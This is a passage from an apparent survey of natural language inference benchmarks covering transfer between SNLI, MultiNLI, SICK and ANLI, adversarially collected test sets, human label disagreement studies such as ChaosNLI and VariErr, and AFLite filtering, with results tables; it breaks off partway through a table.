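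People break the symmetry rule too. *Math Natural Language Inference* (2025) cites a 2017 study in which people labelling SICK, the earlier caption dataset, marked some contradictions in only one direction without noticing. In the 2025 paper's own experiment, language models did this in 49 of 495 cases, which the paper describes as better than the human result. The two results are not directly comparable, because the 2025 experiment used sentences from mathematics.

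Few of the other tests include a human comparison. Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on four of their ten datasets and scored 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited examples than on the originals. They reported accuracy, but not how often a person got a whole contrast set right. Srikanth and Rudinger give no human score for consistency between SNLI hypotheses and their atoms, so it is unclear how far GPT-4o's 87.9 percent falls below what a careful reader would score.

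## Transfer to other inference datasets

Edited SNLI pairs still describe the same photographs in much the same language. In a transfer test, researchers train a model on SNLI and then run it, unchanged, on inference pairs that other people collected from other texts. Clues peculiar to SNLI don't help there, so a good score is evidence that the model can judge whether one sentence follows from another across ordinary English. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the new dataset may also define its labels differently or require facts that the model lacks.

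### SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, trained six models on SNLI, on MultiNLI and on both together. The models were BERT-base and five older kinds of network, including ESIM and KIM. SICK has fewer than 10,000 pairs, so they used it only for testing. In the table, a drop is the difference between a model's score on the new dataset and its score on test pairs from its training source, or from SNLI if it was trained on both.

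| Trained on | Tested on | Older networks (%) | Their drop (points) | BERT-base (%) | Its drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | SNLI | 86.1–88.6 | – | 90.4 | – |
| SNLI | MultiNLI | 55.7–64.2 | 24.4–30.4 | 75.5 | 14.9 |
| SNLI | SICK | 53.1–56.7 | 31.6–33.7 | 56.9 | 33.5 |
| MultiNLI | MultiNLI | 73.1–80.2 | – | 84.0 | – |
| MultiNLI | SNLI | 63.8–69.1 | 7.9–11.1 | 80.4 | 3.6 |
| MultiNLI | SICK | 47.9–54.1 | 19.0–28.9 | 55.0 | 29.0 |
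| Both | SNLI | 86.1–88.8 | – | 90.6 | – |
| Both | SICK | 54.5–57.1 | 31.1–33.0 | 59.1 | 31.5 |

The average drop was 24.9 points. The losses between MultiNLI and SNLI surprised the researchers because crowd workers wrote both datasets under nearly the same instructions. KIM's built-in word knowledge, which had helped it so much on the Glockner set, made little difference. KIM lost 25.5 points on average, compared with 27.0 for ESIM.

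These drops partly reflect how hard each dataset is. BERT scores 6.4 points lower on MultiNLI than on SNLI even when trained on the dataset it is tested on. A fairer comparison is between a transferred model and the same model trained on the target dataset. By that standard, SNLI-trained BERT is 8.5 points behind on MultiNLI, and MultiNLI-trained BERT is 10.0 points behind on SNLI. The older networks are 15.6 to 17.6 points behind on MultiNLI and 19.5 to 22.3 behind on SNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis take the smaller drop from MultiNLI to SNLI as a sign that training on several genres helps, but the fairer comparison doesn't support that.

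A gap of 10 points is still large, since BERT makes twice as many errors on SNLI when trained on MultiNLI instead of SNLI. Unfamiliar subject matter probably explains only part of the gap. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis point out that models lose very little accuracy on MultiNLI genres that are missing from the training data. They suggest that SNLI and MultiNLI may have different annotation artifacts, in which case some of what a model learns from one is useless on the other.

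In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin interprets such drops, like the results with deleted words, as a sign of pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning. This interpretation assumes that the two datasets test the same judgement, but SNLI and SICK do not.

### A pair with two correct labels

One SICK pair has the premise "A young child is running outside over the fallen leaves." In the hypothesis, a young child is lying down on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. SICK labels the pair neutral, but BERT trained on SNLI predicted "contradiction", which Talman and Chatzikyriakidis count as an error.

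Under SNLI's same-picture rule, BERT is right, because one child can't run and lie down at the same time. SICK defines contradiction more narrowly, closer to logical contradiction, so the sentences could describe two different children and both be true. The correct label therefore differs between the datasets, although the sentences and the facts about running and lying down are the same.

Label conventions don't explain every error, however. The researchers list five randomly chosen mistakes that SNLI-trained BERT made on SICK. The pair about the child and one about a man with a camera fit this explanation, but the other three don't. For example, "There is no one typing" contradicts "Someone is typing on a keyboard" under either convention, but BERT answered "neutral". For a premise about a man being knocked off a horse, it answered "contradiction" to the hypothesis that someone was falling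 off one. Five pairs are too few to estimate how much of the 33.5-point drop comes from label conventions.

SICK doesn't follow the narrower convention consistently either. It labels a woman taking off a cloak and a woman putting one on as a contradiction, although the sentences could describe different women. A model could therefore learn SICK's stated rule perfectly and still be marked wrong on pairs like this.

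### How people wrote ANLI to fool a model

Unlike SICK, ANLI was designed to make models fail. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) collected it in three rounds, each aimed at a stronger model.

In each round, a crowd worker received a short passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis that fit the label but might fool the model. The worker saw the probability the model gave each label and could try up to five times in the first round and ten in later rounds. When the model mislabeled a pair, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. The researchers then trained a new model on the collected data and started the next round.

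Round 1 used BERT-large, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, as the target model and took its passages from Wikipedia. Round 2 used several RoBERTa models that were also trained on round 1 and on pairs from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Round 3 used RoBERTa models that were also trained on round 2, and added passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides. The test sets, of 1,000, 1,000 and 1,200 pairs, contain only pairs that the target model misclassified and whose labels people had confirmed. The three labels are equally common.

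| Model | Training data | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | SNLI, MultiNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 91.3 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa | ANLI only | 71.3 | 43.3 | 43.0 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 92.6 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, ANLI | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 | 71.4 |

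RoBERTa scored 92.6 percent on SNLI but 22.1 percent on round 3 of ANLI, well below the 33.3 percent expected from guessing. Training on all four datasets doubled the round 3 score and left the SNLI score unchanged. But in rounds 2 and 3, a version given only the hypotheses came within 3 points of the full model, so much of the improvement could come from clues in ANLI's hypotheses.

### What selection does to a score

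BERT scored zero in round 1 because the researchers kept only examples it got wrong. BERT's prediction matched the writer's label on about 70 percent of the round 1 hypotheses, and people confirmed an error on 18.3 percent. In rounds 2 and 3, confirmed errors fell to 8.1 and 8.6 percent, although the workers earned a bonus for each one. The test sets therefore consist of the small share of hypotheses that produced a confirmed error.

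For a second model, the score depends on how far its errors overlap with those of the target. If A is the target model and B is another model, B's expected accuracy on A's errors is

P(B right | A wrong) = P(B right and A wrong) / P(A wrong).

If A and B make unrelated errors, this equals B's accuracy on all the workers' hypotheses. If B makes every error that A makes, it is zero. The results show this effect. BERT is weaker than RoBERTa on SNLI and MultiNLI, but it scored 6.7 points higher on round 3, where the targets were RoBERTa models.

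In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained 18 models on SNLI and MultiNLI and found a similar pattern. On rounds 2 and 3, most models scored at chance and RoBERTa-large scored well below it. Only the largest versions of DeBERTa, a later Microsoft model, did better than chance.

They also measured the effect of selection on SNLI itself. They fine-tuned a model on part of the training set, trained many simple classifiers on its internal representations, and removed the development pairs that these classifiers usually labelled correctly. When they used a strong model to filter, all 18 models scored between about 35 and 45 percent on the remaining pairs, although the best had scored 93.1 percent on the full set. The remaining pairs had the same type of text, instructions and labels as the full set. Part of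 the loss may come from doubtful labels, because the filter also tended to keep pairs on which annotators had disagreed.

A score near chance on a set selected in this way therefore can't show that a model has no inference ability. But since other people confirmed the labels, the individual errors do show that models with over 90 percent accuracy on SNLI fail on some inferences that ordinary readers can make.

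### Knowledge and longer passages

ANLI also requires skills that photo captions rarely do, such as finding the relevant clause in a paragraph about something else and recognising what it implies. One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field during play, and mentions that the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name follows from the chanting, but the model answered "neutral".

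Nie and colleagues had an expert annotate 500 development pairs from each round, and 58 percent of them required outside knowledge or additional facts, such as the fact that Rwanda is landlocked. About a third of the pairs in the first two rounds involved numbers, mostly dates and ages.

Researchers disagree about whether such failures are failures of inference. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, say that outside knowledge is arguably separate from understanding what sentences entail, but Lappin includes real-world knowledge in his description of the task. On his view, a model that doesn't know that Rwanda is landlocked lacks part of the ability, even if it reasons well from the facts it has. SNLI tests little knowledge of this kind, so a high score on it is weak evidence about whether a model has that part of the ability.

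### A graph-based model on ANLI

In September 2026, *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* reported a direct test of transfer from SNLI to ANLI. Language models first split each sentence into single claims and convert those into three-part statements such as "girl HasProperty young", using 28 permitted relations. The system then adds related facts from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, learns to label pairs from these statements alone, without access to the original sentences.

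| Input | Training | Round 1 (%) | Round 2 (%) | Round 3 (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | SNLI | 28.5 | 33.0 | 32.8 | 89.2 |
| Graphs | SNLI, then ANLI | 57.6 | 48.0 | 44.9 | 78.2 |
| Graphs | SNLI, then ANLI mixed with SNLI | 56.5 | 46.2 | 46.3 | 88.7 |
| Text | Includes ANLI | 70.4 | 57.2 | 55.3 | 91.0 |

The SNLI-trained model scored at chance on rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI. On round 1 it scored 28.5 percent, about three standard errors below chance. Annotators wrote the round 1 pairs to fool BERT, not this model, so the two models probably share some errors.

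This result comes from one small model with an unusual input, and the conversion discards details that ANLI hypotheses often depend on, such as the difference between "since 1953" and "in 1953". The researchers give no ANLI score for a text version trained only on SNLI, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the format. The format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because BERT and RoBERTa also scored below chance on rounds 2 and 3 after training on ordinary text.

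Training on ANLI raised the scores by 12 to 29 points and lowered accuracy on SNLI by 11 points. Similarly, RoBERTa scored 9.1 points lower on SNLI when it was trained on ANLI alone than when it was trained on all four datasets. If training on either dataset taught inference in general, training on one should not make a model so much worse at the other. However, mixing SNLI pairs into the ANLI training avoided the loss and kept SNLI accuracy at 88.7 percent. One model can evidently handle both datasets, though it could do so by learning separate patterns for captions and for long passages.

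The gains on rounds 2 and 3 are also weak evidence of better inference. The graph model scored 48.0 and 44.9 percent, only about 2 points above what RoBERTa scored from the hypotheses alone.

### Larger models and other training data

Larger fine-tuned models transfer much better. In *A Synthetic Data Approach for Domain Generalization of NLI Models*, Hosseini, Petrov and colleagues (2024) trained T5 models on one dataset at a time and tested them on the others. One of these datasets was WANLI, which has 107,885 pairs that GPT-3 wrote and crowd workers labelled.

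| Model | Parameters | Trained on | MultiNLI (%) | ANLI (%) | WANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 60 million | MultiNLI | 83.4 | 31.3 | 56.5 |
| T5-large | 770 million | MultiNLI | 90.8 | 40.2 | 63.6 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | MultiNLI | 92.1 | 55.4 | 65.9 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | ANLI | 90.0 | 73.4 | 67.0 |
| T5-XXL | 11 billion | WANLI | 84.6 | 60.0 | 86.5 |

T5-XXL scored only 1.3 points higher than T5-large on MultiNLI but 15.2 points higher on ANLI. Even the largest model did best on each dataset when trained on it, and Hosseini and colleagues conclude that each test set still has a rather distinctive style.

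The 86.5 percent on WANLI is uncertain, because *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) reports 78.3 percent for a T5 model of the same size trained on the same data. Its ANLI results agree better with those of Hosseini and colleagues. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters. The model that did best on ANLI scored 66.0, 53.5 and 49.6 percent on the three rounds, compared with about 92 percent on its own test set. Some models lose little accuracy on outside data, however. For each of 14 combinations of training and test data across several language tasks, Gupta and colleagues found at least one model that scored above 90 percent on its own test set and lost no more than 3 points on the other.

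The choice of training data also matters. To build WANLI, Liu and colleagues started from MultiNLI pairs on which RoBERTa's confidence had fluctuated during training. They grouped each with four similar pairs and had GPT-3 write new pairs that followed the same pattern. They kept the half on which RoBERTa's predictions seemed least stable. Two crowd workers then labelled each pair, revising or discarding it if necessary.

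RoBERTa-large did better on all eight outside test sets when trained on WANLI than when trained on MultiNLI, which has almost four times as many training pairs. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 89.3 percent on HANS and from 32.4 to 41.1 percent on ANLI. Both models started from the same pretrained network, so the MultiNLI model's lower accuracy came at least partly from its training data rather than from a fixed limit on what the network could learn. The WANLI model's ANLI score was still only about 8 points above chance.

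In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on just 128 SNLI pairs, whereas Hosseini and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on SNLI. They left out neutral pairs, so guessing would score 50 percent. OLMo2 32B, an open language model, scored 98.0 percent on SNLI, 84.1 on MultiNLI and 65.4 on ANLI. OPT 30B, an older model from Meta, scored 96.1, 86.0 and 53.0 on the same datasets. OLMo2 did much better on ANLI but worse on the science questions in SciTail, where it scored 60.7 percent and OPT scored 76.8. The researchers could not establish whether either model had seen the test sets in pretraining.

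They also tested whether improvement on one outside dataset goes with improvement on another. A model that gets better at SNLI during training will often get better at everything, so they first removed that common trend. At each point t in training, they calculated

e(t) = s(t) − f(SNLI accuracy at t),

where s(t) is accuracy on an outside dataset and f is the accuracy predicted from the SNLI score. They then correlated these leftover differences between pairs of outside datasets. Some correlations were strongly positive and others negative, and the same two datasets could give opposite results for different models. Success on MultiNLI, or on any other single dataset, is therefore weak evidence that an SNLI-trained model will succeed on the next one.

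## Human disagreement and errors in the labels

A model that scores 93 percent on SNLI disagrees with the gold label on nearly 700 of the 9,824 test pairs. In some cases the model has drawn the wrong inference, but in others careful people also disagree with the gold label or with one another, so a mismatch there is weak evidence against the model. The highest meaningful score depends on how many pairs people dispute in this way.

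### Agreement among SNLI's annotators

Bowman and colleagues published agreement figures for the 56,951 pairs that received five labels, one from the worker who wrote the hypothesis and four from other annotators.

| Outcome | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| All five labels the same | 58.3 |
| Individual labels that match the gold label | 89.0 |
| Author's label matches the gold label | 91.2 |
| Author's label differs from the gold label | 6.8 |
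| No gold label, because no label got three votes | 2.0 |

They also calculated Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (P − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Here P is how often two annotators give the same pair the same label, and Pe is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. With three equally common labels, Pe is about a third, so the overall kappa of 0.70 means two annotators agreed about 80 percent of the time.

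Neutral lies between entailment and contradiction, so annotators can disagree with a neutral label in either direction. One SNLI premise describes a smiling woman in a costume holding an umbrella, and the hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella." Three annotators chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

### Comparing models with the authors

Among pairs that have a gold label, the author's label matches it 93.1 percent of the time (91.2 / 98.0). The top entry in the official table also has 93.1 percent accuracy, but the author's rate is not a clean human baseline for comparison, because the author's own vote helps set the gold label.

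When the other four annotators split two against two, the author's vote decides the gold label, so the author's label is certain to match it. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) reports that 1,514 of the 10,000 SNLI development pairs, or 15.1 percent, have a gold label with only three votes. The author's label differed from the gold label on 6.8 percent of pairs. If the development set is typical, the author was one of the three voters on at least 15.1 − 6.8 = 8.3 percent of pairs, where the other four annotators alone would have produced no gold label. Without those pairs, the authors' match rate falls from 93.1 percent to (91.2 − 8.3) / (98.0 − 8.3) = 92.4 percent. If the author was always one of the three, it falls to 91.8 percent. The author's vote therefore adds only about a percentage point to the match rate,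 although the remaining pairs are also easier.

Authors also had a different task from a model's. They received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so a mismatch may come from a badly written sentence rather than a wrong inference.

Individual annotators' labels match the gold label 89.0 percent of the time, slightly below the 90 percent threshold and close to the 87.7 percent that Glockner and colleagues give as human accuracy on SNLI. But a model trained on half a million labels can learn which labels annotators usually choose, and so outscore most individuals without reasoning better than they do.

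A fairer standard is the majority vote of new annotators. *OCNLI* (2020), which introduces a Chinese inference dataset, follows a method from Nangia and Bowman's *Human vs. Muppet* (2019). The new annotators study 20 labelled examples and then label a sample, and the researchers compare their majority label with the gold label. On MultiNLI, people score 92.0 percent on the kinds of text in the training set and 92.8 percent on other kinds. T5-XXL scored about the same, at 92.1 percent.

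None of these figures is an upper limit, because a model could learn how one group of annotators labels and so match the gold labels more often than people do. Finding out when that happens requires labels from many more people.

### Fifty ratings for each pair

If disagreement came only from slips and inattention, ratings from a large group would scatter around a single answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, using 500 pairs, 100 from each of five datasets including SNLI. Fifty people rated each pair on a sliding scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable raters and four pairs with too few ratings left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

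They modeled each pair's ratings in two ways, with a single bell curve and with a mixture that could have several peaks. They fitted both models to most of the ratings and checked how well each predicted ten ratings they had held back, since a second peak that appeared by accident would not help to predict new ratings. Most pairs needed only one peak, but about 20 percent had a second one containing more than a fifth of the weight, and the extra peaks generally improved the predictions. People divide into groups on those pairs, and asking more people does not remove the division.

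In a separate experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found no sign that adding context reduces disagreement, even though a reader has to imagine whatever a short sentence leaves out. They showed people a pair of related words, then the sentences containing them, then a whole paragraph, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to read, which may account for part of the rise.

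For the SNLI part of the study, the researchers turned the new ratings into labels by cutting the scale into thirds, and fine-tuned BERT on SNLI with the 100 test pairs removed. The new majority matched the original label on 79 pairs, and BERT matched it on 89. All three agreed on 76, so BERT alone matched the original label on 13 pairs and the new majority alone matched it on 3. A gap that large would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. BERT had evidently learned labeling habits from SNLI's workers that other English speakers do not share.

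Two features of the design make the difference look larger than it would be on the test set. The pairs came from SNLI's training data, where most labels come from the author alone, without a vote. A sliding scale also encourages people to rate a likely statement as nearly true, and dividing the scale into thirds then turns that rating into entailment.

### A hundred labels for each disputed pair

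Nie, who also led the work on ANLI, kept the three ordinary labels in the 2020 study but collected many more votes. The resulting dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 new labels for each of the 1,514 SNLI development pairs whose gold label had three votes, and for each of 1,599 similar pairs from MultiNLI. About 40 percent of workers failed the qualifying test of five easy examples. Other easy examples, mixed in with the real ones, identified workers who stopped paying attention.

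The new majority differed from the gold label on 25.0 percent of the SNLI pairs and 31.8 percent of the MultiNLI pairs. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." The original vote was three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. The new annotators were divided on other pairs, such as one whose premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute at sunrise. For the hypothesis "The person is falling to safety with the parachute," 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

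Many of the changes are to be expected when few people vote on each label. If 60 percent of people favour neutral and 40 percent entailment, a random group of five will have a majority for entailment 32 percent of the time. Differences in instructions may also have contributed. SNLI's annotators judged alternative captions for one photograph, whereas ChaosNLI's instructions, at least in their published short form, mention only a "context" and a "statement", so some people may not have assumed that both sentences described the same picture.

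Nie and colleagues then tested models trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together. They also had a separate group of people supply another 100 labels for each of 200 SNLI pairs, to measure how well one group's labels predict another's.

| Source of the answers | Match with original gold label (%) | Match with new majority (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 44.7 | 53.7 |
| BERT-base | 70.1 | 72.9 |
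| BERT-large | 72.7 | 73.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| Second crowd of 100 people | 77.5 | 94.0 |

RoBERTa-large scores almost the same as the second crowd on the original labels, where the crowd's score has a standard error of about 3 points with 200 pairs. The crowd scores 15 points higher than the model when the new majority labels are used instead. This gap doesn't appear on the standard benchmark because so many of its labels on these pairs differ from what most people would choose.

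All the models agreed with the new SNLI majority labels more often than with the old gold labels, so some answers that had counted as errors were correct by the wider vote. Part of that improvement may come from the new labels being less balanced and therefore easier to guess. On the MultiNLI pairs, the models agreed with the new majority labels less often than with the old ones.

Accuracy also depended on how divided people were. Nie and colleagues sorted the disputed SNLI and MultiNLI pairs by the entropy of their labels,

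H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of people who chose label i. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and highest when the three labels are equally popular. From the least to the most divided group, model accuracy fell from about 90 to about 50 percent, and in the most divided group most models stayed below 60 percent. At that point the majority label itself is close to a coin toss, and Nie and colleagues question whether it is useful to keep competing over these pairs.

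Roughly half of a strong model's errors fall on the disputed pairs, the 15 percent where only three of the five original annotators agreed. RoBERTa-large got 25.1 percent of these 1,514 pairs wrong, or about 380. A RoBERTa model trained on the same two datasets scores 92.6 percent on SNLI as a whole, which would be about 730 errors in a development set of 9,842 labelled pairs. On the remaining pairs, where at least four annotators agreed, accuracy would be about 96 percent.

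The changed labels make up 3.8 percent of the SNLI development set, so a model that always gave the answer most people would choose would score at most about 96.2 percent, and less if some labels with four or five votes would also change. A model could score higher only by matching SNLI's labels in cases where most people would choose a different answer. The published scores of 91 to 93 percent are below this limit, which leaves some room for real improvement.

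### Separating mistakes from different readings

Votes can split because of honest disagreement, mistakes or both, and these causes cannot be separated by counting votes. To distinguish them, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, collected annotators' reasons. Four annotators labelled 500 of the disputed MultiNLI pairs, choosing more than one label if they wished, and wrote a sentence to explain each choice. At least a month later, they reviewed all the explanations for each pair, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation. Disagreement among the remaining labels is human label variation, in which careful annotators read the same pair in different, defensible ways.

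In one pair, the premise is that newspapers may charge only 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, and the hypothesis is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose neutral because the highest price can't be inferred from a low one. One chose entailment and one chose contradiction, but both later rejected their own reasons. Neutral was the only label left, even though two other annotators had found the argument for contradiction acceptable.

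The 500 pairs started with an average of 1.76 different labels each, 878 in total. The check removed 129 of these, about 15 percent, which lowered the average to 1.50. Under a stricter rule that required approval from at least two of the other three annotators, the average was still 1.28. Mistakes are common on disputed pairs, but removing them does not leave every pair with a single right answer.

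The rule can wrongly count a defensible reading as an error, because an annotator may abandon it after reading a persuasive alternative. It can also miss real errors, because an annotator who misunderstands a sentence twice will approve the same mistake twice. The 15 percent figure comes from pairs chosen because their labels were disputed, so it cannot be applied to SNLI as a whole.

An explanation is weak evidence for a label. In *EVADE*, Zuo, Plank and Peng (2025) asked four language models to justify labels for the same 500 pairs and allowed them to decline. Three of the models still wrote explanations for all three labels on every pair. The second round of checking is therefore essential to the method.

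### Habits that enter the gold label

Jiang and de Marneffe (2022), in *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, examined 510 disputed MultiNLI pairs and found ten sources of disagreement, which they group under unclear sentences, incomplete guidelines and annotators' behaviour. For example, if a venue holds 40,000 people but "it's not large enough", readers can reasonably differ over whether it holds "many people", because "many" is unclear. The guidelines are incomplete when they leave open whether two sentences are about the same person or the same time.

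Annotators' behaviour matters most for interpreting a high score. In one example, the premise states that 58 percent of a company's hospital beds lie empty, and the hypothesis adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, so strictly the hypothesis does not follow, but 97 of 100 people accepted it. People tend to overlook such small additions, and a model that learns to do the same will score higher, even though both are logically wrong. It is disputed whether majority opinion can define entailment at all.

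Individual annotators differ in how often they choose each label. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, compared the four VariErr annotators and found that one chose neutral 44 percent of the time and another nearly 60 percent, on the same pairs. Some annotators gave the same reason for different labels. For example, two people might both point out that the premise never mentions something, but one chooses neutral and the other contradiction.

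*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses VariErr's repeated judgements to estimate lasting differences between annotators separately from the difficulty of each pair. The SNLI gold labels do not separate the two. Four of the five votes on every test pair came from a closed group of about 30 workers, so any preference the group shared became part of the gold labels.

### Relabelling neutral SNLI pairs in 2026

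*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar approach to SNLI pairs, which VariErr does not include, using the original captions. Five people labelled each of 225 pairs originally labelled neutral, explained their choice and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. The same five people later judged each hypothesis against the photograph instead of the caption.

| Votes on the caption version | Pairs | Average confidence |
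|---|---|---|
| Five for one label | 105 | 5.39 |
| Four to one | 68 | 4.94 |
| Three to two | 39 | 4.67 |
| Three, one and one | 9 | 4.82 |
| Two, two and one | 4 | 4.75 |

Annotators agreed unanimously on fewer than half of the pairs. Most pairs kept neutral as their majority label, but 31 changed to entailment. For a caption about a dog playing with a football, three annotators thought it was impossible to tell whether "the dog is happy", and two thought a dog at play is obviously happy.

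Confidence fell only slightly as disagreement grew. In a three-to-two split, an average confidence of 4.67 is hard to reach unless people on both sides are fairly sure of their answers, and Riedler and colleagues interpret such cases as competing readings that people hold with confidence. Seeing the photograph changed the majority label on about half of the pairs, but the number with a unanimous vote fell from 105 to 92. People disagreed more when they had more information, as they did with the longer contexts in Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's experiment.

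The 31 changed labels cannot be used to estimate an error rate for SNLI. The researchers chose the 225 pairs so that, according to an earlier dataset, a third would become entailments and a third contradictions when the picture replaced the caption. Such pairs are probably closer to the boundary between labels than a typical neutral pair. Most of the 21 annotators were not native English speakers, though they rated their own reading ability highly. Three were authors of the study, but leaving out their votes did not change the main findings.

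Riedler and colleagues also tested 13 models that accept both text and images, without training them on the task. On the captions, two of the models, InternVL3.5-4B and Qwen3VL-8B, matched the new majority 91.4 percent of the time. The labels in this sample are much easier to guess than those in SNLI, so this result is less impressive than a fine-tuned model's similar score on SNLI. At most 190 of the 221 pairs with a clear winner are neutral, so a system that always answered neutral could score up to 86 percent. The result still shows that a model can agree closely with a new group of people, at least on pairs of this kind. The models were most accurate where the people agreed with one another.

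### How much logical words contribute

Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, measured how much of the disagreement between people was over words such as "not", "every" and "only", using all 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. If people mostly disagreed over such words, the disputed pairs would test logic, and a model's errors on them would be more serious.

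The study relies on monotonicity, which describes whether a sentence stays true when a word is replaced by a more general or more specific one. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", so the position of "dogs" is upward monotone. "No dogs bark" entails "No puppies bark" but not "No animals bark", so the direction is reversed. A reader who only checks whether the hypothesis is a vaguer description of the same scene will usually be right when the position is upward monotone but may be wrong when the direction is reversed.

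A program sorted the hypotheses into four classes by the words they contained. Annotators disagreed slightly less about hypotheses with no word that reverses or blocks the upward direction. But the four classes explained only 3.3 to 3.6 percent of the variance in entropy, and a model with 20 such features explained 5.0 percent. Among the pairs that ChaosNLI shares with VariErr, Choi also found no detectable difference in the share of labels that were errors between hypotheses with and without a reversing or blocking word.

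Even the small difference between the groups is uncertain. Choi checked 300 hypotheses by hand, and the program's error rate was high enough that errors concentrated in certain pairs could have produced most of the difference. ChaosNLI also leaves out pairs on which people mostly agreed, which narrows the range of disagreement to explain, and few SNLI hypotheses contain the relevant words. Within those limits, the results suggest that most disagreement comes from other sources, such as differences over word meaning, background knowledge and how much a reader may assume.

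### What a gain above 90 percent can mean

An improvement from 90 to 93 percent could come from better inference or from better prediction of how one pool of annotators labels. The ChaosNLI results can be used to look for both. When trained on SNLI and MultiNLI together, BERT-base scores 90.6 percent on SNLI and RoBERTa 92.6 percent, a difference of about 197 pairs in a set the size of the development set. On the 1,514 disputed pairs, where the original annotators barely had a majority, RoBERTa-large matches 4.8 percentage points more of the original labels than BERT-base, or about 73 pairs. So roughly a third of the gain comes from disputed pairs, and the rest from pairs on which nearly all the annotators agreed. This split is approximate because the figures come from different training runs.

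The gain on agreed pairs is hard to attribute to the quirks of a few annotators, though it could still come from clues in the wording. On disputed pairs, a model that had only learned the original annotators' habits better should gain more against the old labels than against labels from a new crowd. RoBERTa-large beats BERT-base by 5.8 points against the new majority, at least as much as against the old labels. This suggests that RoBERTa-large is better at judging what ordinary readers would conclude. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's comparison suggests that the annotators' habits matter too, since BERT sided with SNLI's original labels on many pairs where new raters did not.

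Further improvement in predicting the new majority labels would barely raise the score. Suppose RoBERTa-large improved until it predicted those labels on disputed pairs as well as the second crowd did, raising its accuracy there from 79 to 94 percent. Its agreement with the original gold labels on those pairs would rise only from 74.9 to about 77.5 percent. Its accuracy on the full development set would rise by about 0.4 points, which is less than the difference between published results for the same model.

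## Retraining experiments that remove the shortcuts

Tests on a finished model can show that it responds to clues in the wording, but not whether it needed them to score above 90 percent. To find out, researchers retrain the model in a way that gives it little chance to learn a particular shortcut, then test it again. If the retrained model keeps its score on ordinary SNLI pairs, the shortcut wasn't necessary for that score, although the original model may still have used it. If the score falls, the shortcut may have been necessary, but the score could also have fallen because the change removed useful training data.

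### Filtering out predictable pairs

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, filtered SNLI with an algorithm called AFLite, which needs no prior list of shortcuts. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the training data, then set that tenth aside. Use the model's last layer before the output to turn every remaining pair into a list of numbers.
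2. Train a simple linear classifier on the numbers for 50,000 random pairs and have it label the rest. Do this 64 times with different random choices.
3. Give each pair a predictability score, which is the share of correct labels it received when it was outside the classifier's training data.
4. Delete the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, but keep any pair that scores below 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on what is left until fewer than 10,000 pairs reach 0.75.

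This reduced the training set from about 550,000 pairs to 92,000. Le Bras and colleagues also filtered the development pairs, so the models in the last two columns below had different test data as well as different training data.

| Model or reader | All of SNLI (%) | Random 92,000 training pairs (%) | Filtered using ESIM (%) | Filtered using RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 92.6 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 62.6 |
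| BERT | 91.3 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 57.0 |
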